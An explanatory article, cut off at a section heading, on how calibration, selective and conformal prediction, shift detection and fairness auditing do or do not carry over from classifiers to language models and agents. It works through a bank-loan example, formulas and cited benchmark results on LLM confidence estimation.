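# Which safety tools built for predictive classifiers carry over to generative agents

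## What do the four tools do for a classifier, and what do they assume?

Calibration, selective prediction, distribution-shift detection and fairness auditing are four families of statistical methods for judging how far to rely on a machine-learning model. Researchers developed them for classifiers, which assign each input one label, or a probability for each label, from a fixed list. Much of the AI now in use consists instead of generators, which produce open-ended output. The best known are large language models, networks that write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An agent is a generator that acts over several steps by calling tools, such as a database or an email account, and reading what they return. People who deploy generators and agents want the assurances that the four methods give for classifiers, but it is not clear that the methods can provide them.

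A bank could use a classifier, a generator and an agent on the same loan application. The classifier takes the applicant's income, debts and payment history and gives a probability for each of two labels, "will repay" and "will default". The generator is a chatbot that answers applicants' questions, such as whether paying off a car loan first would improve their chances. The agent processes the whole file. It requests a missing payslip, queries the credit bureau, enters the figures in the bank's system and drafts the decision letter. A trajectory is the full record of the agent's actions during one task and the observations that came back.

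### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with how often it is right. Confidence here means the probability that the classifier gives to the label it picks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition as

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If the screening model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 applications it labels with a confidence of 0.8 will have the right label. If only 70 do, the model is overconfident by 10 percentage points at that confidence level.

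Nobody can check the condition at every value of p, since a finite test set has few predictions, or none, at exactly 0.8137. The usual way round this is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|,

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n the total. In a test set of 1,000 applications, the bin above would add one percentage point to the ECE. The figure depends somewhat on how the analyst draws the bins. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey with experiments, point out that the choice of bins can even change which of two methods comes out ahead.

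A model can also have a low ECE and be useless. Suppose that 80% of applicants repay. A model that ignores the application and returns "will repay, 0.8" for everyone has an ECE of zero, but it cannot help the bank choose between applicants. The Brier score can distinguish this model from a more useful one. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The constant guess scores 0.16. A model that gives half the applicants 0.95 and the other half 0.65, and is right at those rates, is just as well calibrated but scores about 0.14. Its score is lower because it separates safe cases from doubtful ones, which statisticians call resolution.

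The standard repair for poor calibration is temperature scaling. A neural classifier computes a raw score z for each label, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. Temperature scaling first divides every score by a single positive number T:

probabilities = softmax(z / T).

A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. With two labels, a T of 1.64 lowers a confidence of 0.8 to 0.7, which would close the gap in the example. It lowers a confidence of 0.9 to 0.79. The developer chooses the T that gives the true labels in a held-out dataset the highest likelihood. Dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change which is largest, so the predicted labels stay the same.

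The 2017 paper found, surprisingly, that one parameter was enough. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%. Temperature scaling cut it to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, a far more flexible correction with thousands of parameters, overfitted the held-out data and raised the ECE to 25.49%. These figures come from old networks, but the method has lasted, and the widely used software library Scikit-learn now includes it. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the scores that never changes the predicted labels.

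Guo and colleagues stated the condition that the training, held-out and test data all come from the same distribution. A T that the bank fitted on last year's applicants may therefore be wrong for this year's if the applicants have changed.

### Selective prediction and conformal prediction

Calibration by itself does not change any decisions. Selective prediction changes them by having the system answer only when a confidence score passes a threshold and abstain otherwise. For the bank, abstaining means sending the file to a human underwriter.

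Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimal rule for setting the confidence threshold. In its general form, the system should abstain when the expected loss from its best available answer exceeds the loss from abstaining. If a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of c, the system should answer only when its confidence is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of c = 0.2, which puts the threshold at 0.8. An overconfident model will answer some cases it should refer. If the screening model reports 0.85 confidence but is right only 70% of the time, the bank decides those files at an expected loss of 0.3 each when it could have referred them at a loss of 0.2.

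The cost of abstaining is often unknown. The bank might instead cap its error rate and answer as many files as it can, or fix the share of files it answers and minimize the error rate. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that both of these formulations lead to the same strategy as the one with a known cost, which is a threshold on expected loss. They also showed that a score that ranks inputs correctly by risk is enough, provided someone then tunes the threshold on data. So a badly calibrated classifier can be an excellent selective predictor. With only two labels, temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking, so if the bank refers the tenth of its files on which the classifier is least confident, it will refer the same files before and after the correction.

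Two quantities describe how well the arrangement works. Coverage here means the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) measured the trade-off between them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Their network mislabelled about 6.5% of the images when it had to answer every time. They used the largest softmax probability as the confidence score and chose a threshold on about 5,000 labelled images to keep the true selective risk below a target with probability 99.9%. They then tested the threshold on roughly 5,000 other images.

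| Target error rate | Error among answered images | Share of images answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 79% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 85% |
| 3% | 2.6% | 90% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 96% |

Declining to classify the fifth of the images that the model was least confident about cut the error rate about sevenfold. Harder tasks require declining more often. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the same method could guarantee a 2% error rate while answering almost 60% of the time, even under a generous rule that counts a prediction as right if the true category is among the model's top five guesses.

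Conformal prediction also uses held-out data to set a threshold, but the system returns a set of labels instead of abstaining, and the guarantee concerns how often the set contains the truth. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the recipe. For a bank that wants its sets to contain the true label 90% of the time, it runs as follows:

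1. Take 500 past applications with known outcomes that played no part in training.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label, so that a high score marks a bad miss.
3. Sort the scores and take the 451st smallest as the threshold q. (In general, with n cases and a permitted error rate α, the rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.)
4. For each new application, return every label whose probability is at least 1 − q.

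If the set holds only "will repay", the bank can act on it. A set with both labels in it amounts to a referral.

The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning they could be shuffled without changing their joint distribution. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that exchangeability makes ranks uniform, so the new application's score is equally likely to land in any of the 501 positions. It therefore falls at or below the threshold with a probability of at least 451 in 501, just over 90%, even if the model is inaccurate.

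The word "coverage" has a second meaning here, the share of cases in which the output set contains the truth. This share is an average over all applicants, so it can hide differences between subgroups. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the simple recipe above tends to miss the truth too often on hard subgroups and to be needlessly cautious on easy ones.

### Detecting a change in the inputs

A fitted temperature and a conformal threshold both depend on new inputs resembling old ones. Shift detection looks for cases where they don't. One form checks whether a single input is unusual, and the other checks whether a batch of inputs differs from an earlier batch.

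The simplest detector for a single input uses the classifier's confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed flagging any input whose maximum softmax probability is low. The detector was meant to catch out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike those in a stated reference set, usually the training data. The paper evaluated it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ordinary input gets a higher score (here, maximum softmax probability) than a randomly chosen OOD one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

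A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 reached an AUROC of 95% at telling CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of landscapes and rooms. But the raw probability is a poor measure of familiarity. In the same experiments, a network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. Detection still reached an AUROC of 90% because real digits got even higher confidence. It worked far less well when the shift was subtle. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text reached an AUROC of only 61% at telling newspaper text from blog posts. A bank should expect subtle shifts, because even its unusual applications will be loan applications.

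Other detectors look inside the network. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024), a study of spotting new kinds of fault in images, uses a detector based on Mahalanobis distance as one of its baselines. Let h be the list of numbers by which the network represents an input internally, μ the average of h over the training examples of one class, and Σ their covariance, which records how the numbers vary together. The squared distance is

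d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

and the detector flags an input that is far from every class. Because of Σ, unusual combinations count as well as extreme values. An income and a debt that are each unremarkable can lie far out if almost nobody has both. Still, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) judged the plain maximum probability to be a general-purpose baseline that was hard to beat.

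Scoring inputs one at a time misses a change in the mix. Suppose that 10% of last year's loan applicants were self-employed and that this month 30% are. No self-employed applicant is unusual individually, so no score raises an alarm, yet the screening model is now being used on a different population. A two-sample test compares the two batches directly. In the permutation version, the analyst measures the difference between the batches, pools them, splits the pool at random thousands of times, and counts how often a random split gives a difference at least as large as the real one. If that almost never happens, the batches probably come from different populations. The null hypothesis is that the batches are exchangeable, which conformal prediction assumes. Rejecting it gives the bank evidence that something has changed, but doesn't show whether the model's predictions have got worse.

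### Fairness between groups

Group fairness means that some statistic is equal across demographic groups. *Generalizing Fairness to Generative Language Models via Reformulation of Non-discrimination Criteria* (Sterlie, Weng and Feragen, 2024) sets out the three standard criteria for classifiers. Let A be the applicant's group, Y the true outcome and R the model's score or decision.

- **Independence** requires R to be statistically independent of A. The bank approves the same share of each group.
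- **Separation** requires R to be independent of A given Y. Among people who would repay, the bank approves the same share of each group, and likewise among people who would default.
- **Sufficiency** requires Y to be independent of A given R. Among approved applicants, the same share of each group goes on to repay, and likewise among rejected ones.

Suppose 80% of one group and 60% of another would repay a loan, and the model satisfies separation by approving 90% of the would-be repayers and 20% of the would-be defaulters in each group. The bank then approves 76% of the first group and 62% of the second, which violates independence. The model also violates sufficiency, because 95% of approved applicants in the first group repay, compared with 87% in the second.

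The conflict remains even for a model that makes no mistakes. It would approve 80% of the first group and 60% of the second, which satisfies separation and sufficiency but violates independence. When base rates differ, a model that does make mistakes generally cannot satisfy even separation and sufficiency together. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg et al., 2016) proves a version of this for risk scores. A score that is calibrated within each group cannot also give both groups the same average score among people with the same true outcome, unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. An auditor therefore has to choose a criterion before measuring anything, and the choice is a judgement about what the bank owes to whom. All three criteria compare averages, so a model can satisfy one and still treat a particular applicant or subgroup badly.

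### What the tools take for granted

These methods assume a fixed list of labels and one right answer for each input, which somebody can check. They also assume a known reference population, relative to which "unfamiliar", "average" and "exchangeable" are defined. Finally, they assume that each prediction is a single decision that does not alter later inputs.

The screening model meets the tools' assumptions only roughly. The bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, so even for this classifier the right answer is missing for some applicants. A recession also changes who applies. The assumptions still hold closely enough for the calculations to be meaningful.

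A generator meets the assumption of a fixed list of labels only in a narrow sense. At each step, a language model is a classifier whose labels are the tokens in its vocabulary, so anyone can compute an ECE over its next-token predictions. Mattei and Loureiro distinguish this next-token calibration from semantic calibration, which concerns whether answers to questions are right. An applicant who asks the chatbot about a car loan cares whether the answer is right. The number of possible answers is practically unlimited, and many give the same advice in different words, so a useful confidence has to attach to meanings rather than strings of text. Developers of language models also use temperature differently. They mostly set it by hand to control how varied the text is, and seldom fit it to labelled data.

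A generative agent's output often has no checkable right answer either. "Pay off the car loan first" may be good advice for one applicant and bad advice for another with the same income, and a reply can be accurate in three sentences and misleading in the fourth. Sterlie and colleagues faced this problem in fairness auditing, where separation and sufficiency both require a true outcome Y. Open-ended text has no such outcome, so they built prompts around questions that already had a correct answer. Both criteria can then be applied, but only to a small part of what a chatbot does.

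The screening model's reference population is its training set, a table of past applicants. The chatbot's training set is a large part of the public web, and almost any question resembles something in it. The assumption of a reference population can still partly hold, because the bank can choose its own reference set, such as last quarter's customer questions. The result then shows how unusual a question is for the bank, which may have little to do with how well the model handles it.

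The assumption that a decision does not alter later inputs holds for a chatbot that answers one question, less well in a long conversation, and not at all for an agent. If the agent misreads a payslip and enters the wrong income, its next query to the credit bureau uses the wrong figure, the reply reflects that figure, and every later step relies on a file containing the agent's error. Lin and colleagues list the problems this causes for the classifier's measures. Exchangeability fails across steps that depend on their history. ECE needs a correctness label for each prediction, and in the middle of a task there often isn't one. The curve of error against share answered omits the consequences of stopping halfway, such as unfinished work or an action that nobody can undo. Well-calibrated steps also don't guarantee a well-calibrated task.

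The bank can avoid some of this by treating each completed file as one case with one outcome, because whole files may be exchangeable even when the steps inside them are not. But the bank then gets a confidence score for the file only after the letter has gone out.

### Three tests of carrying over

A tool can carry over to agents in one respect and fail in another, so the question "Does calibration work for agents?" is too broad. Three tests distinguish these respects.

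The definition test is whether the quantity still means anything. For the chatbot, P(correct | confidence = p) = p makes sense once someone has defined a correct reply and the reply's confidence. The measurement test is whether anyone can estimate the quantity from data they could realistically collect. The bank needs people or software to grade the replies, enough graded replies in every bin, and some idea of how often the graders are wrong. The benefit test is whether using the measurement has been shown to improve decisions. For the bank, this means showing that fewer applicants act on bad advice when the chatbot refers its low-confidence answers to staff, and that the improvement is worth the staff's time.

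Even for classifiers, a measure being meaningful and measurable is weak evidence that it is useful. A classifier that always predicts 0.8 has zero calibration error if the outcome occurs 80% of the time, but its predictions help nobody. Angelopoulos and Bates note that conformal prediction's coverage guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise. The prediction sets then contain randomly chosen labels, with just enough of them to include the true label as often as promised.

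Even the best classifier results fall a little short of the benefit test. Geifman and El-Yaniv cut the error rate on photographs, but abstaining carried no penalty and no human had to take over the rejected ones. A bank pays for each referral, and its underwriters also make mistakes, sometimes on the same files that were hard for the model. A fair test would compare the decisions that the bank and its model jointly reach with and without the tool.

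## Can confidence be calibrated when one answer has many wordings?

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes. The product of these probabilities is easy to compute, but it is the probability of the whole string, not the probability that the answer is right.

The main obstacle to calibration is that different wordings of the same answer divide the probability between them. Suppose that a model, asked for the capital of France, gives "Paris" a probability of 0.4, "It's Paris" 0.3 and "The capital of France is Paris" 0.2. At least 90% of its answers would name Paris, but no single string has a probability above 0.4. The problem is worse for long answers. If every token in a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36, even if the only doubt is about phrasing. Developers can correct for length by averaging the log-probability over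 the tokens, but the average still mixes doubt about words with doubt about facts. A string can also be probable just because people often write it, as with popular misconceptions.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording because the whole answer is a single token (A, B, C or D). *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) notes that the next-token probabilities of pretrained models are often calibrated on such questions.

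### Semantic entropy

For free text, one way to attach confidence to meanings is to put the same question to the model several times and measure how much the answers disagree in meaning. Entropy is a standard measure of disagreement. It is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of samples in each category, and its unit is the nat. Suppose that ten samples come back in ten different wordings, eight of which mean Paris and two Lyon. Then

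entropy over strings = −10 × (0.1 ln 0.1) = 2.30 nats,

entropy over meanings = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50 nats.

The first figure is the highest possible with ten samples, which suggests a model that is guessing wildly. The second shows a model that mostly gives one answer.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a general method:

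1. Sample several answers to the question. They used ten.
2. Take the answers one at a time. If an answer and a member of an existing group entail each other, meaning that each would have to be true if the other were, add the answer to that group. Otherwise start a new group. Another language model judges the entailment.
3. Estimate the probability of each group, either by adding up the probabilities of its strings or by counting its share of the samples, and compute the entropy over groups.

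Entailment has to run both ways because a more specific answer entails a vaguer one. "Paris, in the north of France" entails "Paris", but the reverse doesn't hold.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using models from 2023. It distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings.

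The method requires ten generations per question plus the entailment checks. If all ten answers differ in meaning, there are 45 pairs to compare, each in both directions. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) proposes a substitute that takes less computation, predicting the entropy from the model's internal activations. The grouping can also go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a broadcaster's digital service was launched, it answered 1998 in some samples and 1 October 1998 in others. The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. Whether a year and a full date count as the same answer depends on why someone is asking.

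A more serious limitation is that semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats consistently. If a model has learned from its training data that Sydney is the capital of Australia, all ten samples will give that answer and the entropy will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They state that it doesn't guarantee factual accuracy.

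### How training creates and destroys calibration

An entropy of 0.50 nats isn't a probability, so it can rank answers but can't be calibrated as it stands. Nakkiran and colleagues instead use the share of samples in the largest group, which they call the semantic confidence. In the Paris example, it is 0.8. A model is semantically calibrated if this share matches how often the most common answer is right. This is the classifier's definition of calibration, with groups of same-meaning answers as the labels, so it carries over to short answers if the analyst specifies how to group them.

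It would be surprising if models satisfied this condition by accident, since pretraining only rewards them for predicting the next token. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation in three steps:

1. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no adjustment of a certain simple kind would lower its prediction loss. Suppose that a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Shifting probability away from every wording of its favourite answer, until the total is 60%, would reduce the loss by about 0.02 nats per question.
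2. They assume that pretraining leaves no such gains on the table when the adjustment is easy to learn. Earlier theoretical work gives this partial support.
3. They argue that the adjustment is easy to learn when the model can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers would divide among meanings. It has to start shifting probability with the first token, before it has settled on a wording.

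The third step requires the model to predict its own answers, not the right answer. This is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but often not for a long mathematics problem, where the final answer depends on working that the model has not yet written. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibration when a model uses chain-of-thought, writing out its reasoning before it answers. It also doesn't cover models after most forms of post-training, the training that follows next-word prediction, because reinforcement learning optimizes something other than prediction loss.

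Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, sampled 50 answers per question and grouped them by meaning. Nearly all the base models, which have had no post-training, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. This held even for models with under a billion parameters, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

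Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. In one model family, the base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version that was then also trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, which was significantly miscalibrated. This is consistent with the theory, since imitation training uses the same loss as pretraining.

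Chain-of-thought made base models underconfident on mathematics. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 are spread among different wrong ones. The semantic confidence is only 0.6, but the most common answer is right. If this happens on nearly every problem, accuracy is close to 100% and confidence is far below it. Underconfidence is less dangerous than overconfidence, but it would still cause a system to refer many good answers to a human.

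The researchers also trained small add-ons to five base models to predict how each model's answers would be distributed. The models whose distributions were easier to predict were also better calibrated, which supports the proposed mechanism more directly. But almost everyone now uses models that have had extensive post-training and that reason before answering. The calibration of these models needs to be measured and, if necessary, repaired.

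### Other sources of confidence

A developer can also ask the model how sure it is. This verbalized confidence needs only one generation and no access to the model's internals, but it changes with the wording of the question. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (April 2025), Han, Lee and colleagues gave o3 easy school mathematics problems. It was right 97% of the time but reported an average confidence of 84%. When they also asked it to explain its confidence, the average rose to 90% and the calibration error fell from 24% to 9%, although o3 did not supply the explanation.

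A fourth option is to train a probe, a simple statistical model that reads the network's internal activations. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For one model, they grouped questions of similar accuracy and found a correlation of 0.80 between a weighted sum of the activations and how often the model answered correctly over 50 attempts. On individual test questions, the probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy.

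Another weighted sum predicted the confidence the model would state. The two sets of weights were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean they pointed the same way). The activations therefore contained information about accuracy that the stated confidence largely did not reflect. Miao and Ungar then adjusted the activations to move the stated confidence towards the probe's estimate, which improved calibration four- to sevenfold.

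Probes need labelled questions to train on, and they may not work on other kinds of questions. In Farquhar and colleagues' comparison, a probe had an average AUROC of only 0.687, and it did worse when trained on one question set and tested on another.

| Source of confidence | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Output probabilities from one generation | Mixes doubt about wording with doubt about meaning |
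| Sampling agreement | Ten or more generations and a way to group them | Misses errors that the model repeats |
| Verbalized confidence | One generation | Often sits at a few high values and changes with the prompt |
| Internal probe | Activations and labelled questions | Can fail on new kinds of question |

### Two benchmarks that seem to disagree

Recent tests of verbalized confidence give very different impressions. The more encouraging one is *Confidence Bench* (July 2026), for which ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that they could not leak into training data. The questions are split equally among physical scenarios, calculations, recall of a particular word from a well-known book, and practically unknowable facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. For each question, each of 15 models chose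 one of four options and gave a probability that its choice was right.

The researchers scored the answers with the Brier score, where lower is better. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence every time gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both from early 2026, each scored 0.103. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, and the weakest, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

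The tie between the volunteer and the best models is a little misleading, because the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it could have scored 0.143 by reporting 82.7% confidence every time. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly and would have scored 0.208 by doing the same. (The volunteer's results for the four types of question average 66%, which would raise that score to 0.224.) Since both scored about 0.104, the volunteer's confidence did more to separate right answers from wrong ones. One volunteer doesn't represent people in general, but the result does not show that models have caught up with humans at judging their own answers.

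Results are less encouraging on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 subject experts. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which is like the ECE but squares the gaps before averaging them, then takes the square root. In late November 2026, the top model had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%. The second had an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of 20%, and the third had almost the same accuracy as the second but an error of 51%. When the exam came out in early 2025, models typically had errors above 80% and accuracies below 10%.

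Han and colleagues showed that even a lower calibration error can mean very little. They replaced each model's stated confidence with a random number between 0 and 100. For o3, the random numbers gave an error of 36%, hardly worse than the 34% from its own stated confidence. In a similar calculation for a model with about 50% accuracy, random confidence gives an error of just under 30%. By that standard, the stated confidence of the leaderboard's top model is worse calibrated than random numbers, while the second-place model's is better.

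The benchmarks' different measures don't explain their disagreement. A table on the wiki page *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, one of the two best models on ConfidenceBench, a calibration error of 50% on the exam. The Brier score can't be lower than the square of this error, so the model's Brier score on the exam must have been at least 0.25, compared with 0.103 on ConfidenceBench.

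Much of the difference probably comes from how the questions were chosen. Humanity's Last Exam accepted exact-answer questions only if several leading models got them wrong. This can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right. On a test made up of only the 200 questions it got wrong, it would have 80% confidence and no correct answers. Newer models weren't used to filter the questions, but they are likely to get many of the same ones wrong. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. The wiki page cites an investigation suggesting that this is true of about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. A model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is scored as confidently wrong.

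ConfidenceBench, by contrast, makes some of the uncertainty easy to recognise. A model can detect that it has no information about a kiosk in Madrid, and the instructions specify 25% as the right figure for a guess. A hard chemistry question contains no such clear sign that the model doesn't know the answer.

A model's calibration depends on the questions it is asked, so neither result describes its calibration in general. A bank whose customers mostly ask routine questions would learn little about its own chatbot from either benchmark. It would need graded answers to a few hundred of its customers' questions.

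### Repairing the confidence

With such a set of graded answers, the bank could rescale the confidence much as it would for a classifier. It converts each confidence c into log-odds, ln(c / (1 − c)), divides by a fitted number T and converts back. If answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right only 75% of the time, a T of 2 lowers that confidence to 0.75. The same T would lower the 0.8 for Paris to 0.67. The bank should apply the correction to the final confidence rather than change the temperature at which the model generates text, because a different temperature could change the answers as well as how much the samples agree.

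Rescaling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't help if the model reports 95% for nearly everything. It also depends on the questions used to fit it. In the tests by Han and colleagues, o3 was overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam, with 55% confidence and 20% accuracy, and underconfident on school mathematics. A correction that improved calibration on one would have worsened it on the other.

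A more ambitious repair is to reward the model for good confidence during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, describe a method called RLCR, which uses the reward

R = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier score with a minus sign. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability of being right. If that probability is p and the model reports it honestly, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². The reward therefore still rises with accuracy.

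Without the first term, a model could earn the maximum reward by giving answers it was sure were wrong and reporting zero confidence in them. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) keeps an accuracy reward for this reason.

The formula works less well in practice than in theory. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with RLCR and found that its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model became less overconfident on average but no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Its accuracy also dropped by 39.1% between an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems, while its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

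Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the confidence that models express before this training. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model produces, so a model that almost never outputs a confidence of 0.3 has almost no chance to learn when 0.3 would be right.

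A remedy called CalibSFT trains the model, before reinforcement learning, on examples that cover the whole range of confidence levels. It samples 50 responses to each question and gives each response a target halfway between the success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right responses get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. CalibSFT then balances the examples so that every target value is equally common. All five reinforcement-learning methods tested produced lower calibration errors, better discrimination and similar accuracy across 16 benchmarks when they started from this model.

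Finlay and colleagues address a different weakness, the use of one confidence figure for two purposes. Before a model starts reasoning, its confidence can only reflect how often it solves similar problems, but afterwards it can reflect the particular answer. CALIBER has the model give a figure at each stage, and trains the first on the success rate over many attempts and the second on whether the answer was right. With a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, this cut the ECE by 52.5% compared with the best single-figure method, while accuracy stayed within 2.1 percentage points of the best result. A confidence figure given before the work begins would be especially useful for agents, whose mistakes can be hard to undo.

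All these rewards depend on a program that can check the answer. Mathematics has one, but advice about a car loan doesn't.

### Long answers

A paragraph of advice may contain ten claims, some right and some wrong, so a single probability that "the answer is right" has little meaning. The natural solution is to give each claim its own confidence. Regenerating a sentence and comparing the versions doesn't measure that confidence, because the model may write about someone's family the first time and their career the next, and those versions differ in subject without disagreeing.

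Farquhar and colleagues got round this in a test on biographies. They had GPT-4 write about 21 little-known people and split the text into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. They averaged the entropy across each claim's questions to get its uncertainty score. This method detected false claims better than asking the model directly whether each claim was likely to be true, but it requires dozens of extra queries for a single paragraph.

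Claims in the same answer also affect each other. If a model invents a university for the subject of a biography, it may then invent a graduation year and a thesis topic to match. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied such runs of false claims in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Later claims in a run outnumbered first claims by nearly four to one, and their semantic entropy was 28–34% lower, so the detector gave weaker warnings for most of the errors. In the largest of the four models, a claim was 1.71 times as likely to be false if the one before it was false. Difficult topics may explain some of that, although Chakrabarti tried to limit their effect by using only answers that mixed true and false claims.

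Because of this dependence, multiplying the confidences of the separate claims doesn't give the confidence of the whole answer. If ten independent claims each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 35%. If errors tend to occur together, that chance is higher, but an answer with one error is likely to contain several. The separate confidences don't determine the chance that the whole answer is true or how many errors to expect when it isn't.

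### Must a calibrated model hallucinate?

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a result that seems to make calibration itself a cause of false statements. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody could work out from other facts. Leaving out some small terms, the bound is

rate of hallucination ≥ share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data − miscalibration.

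The reasoning starts from the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical result. If 20% of the facts in a large sample appear only once, then about 20% of the facts in new text from the same source will not have appeared in the sample. A model that only repeated facts from its training data would give those facts 100% of its probability, when they should get about 80%. To be calibrated, it has to devote roughly 20% of its output to statements that are not in that data. False birthdays vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of those statements will be wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

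The theorem uses "calibrated" in an unusual sense, comparing how often a model writes certain statements with how often they occur in real text. The calibration discussed so far compares confidence with accuracy, and a model can achieve it without inventing anything. It can decline to give the birthday, or guess with a stated confidence of 1 in 365. Declining makes the model a worse imitation of its training text, and the bound accounts for this by subtracting miscalibration.

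The bound also doesn't imply that a model must make errors about facts that appear many times in the training data, or about matters that follow rules, such as arithmetic. It applies to a pretrained model that imitates text, and post-training can move a model away from imitation. Reducing invented facts therefore doesn't have to make a model's confidence less trustworthy.

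## Do well-calibrated steps add up to a well-calibrated task?

Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can give a badly wrong estimate of how likely the whole task is to succeed, even if the confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated. For example, if a bank's agent is processing a loan file and is 90% sure that it read the payslip correctly and 90% sure that it queried the right person at the credit bureau, this method estimates an 81% chance that the file will come out right.

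Lin and colleagues define calibration separately for steps and for whole tasks. Their condition for steps is the one used for classifiers, P(Y_t = 1 | c_t = p) = p, where c_t is the agent's confidence in step t, and Y_t is 1 if that step succeeds and 0 if it fails.

Now let Y be 1 if the whole task succeeds, and let r_t be the agent's estimate, after step t, of the probability that it will. These estimates are calibrated if

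P(Y = 1 | r_t = r) = r, for every r and separately for every t,

where the probability is taken over the trajectories that reach step t. An agent that is too pessimistic at the start and too optimistic at the end fails this definition, even if the two errors cancel on average.

### Why the product goes wrong

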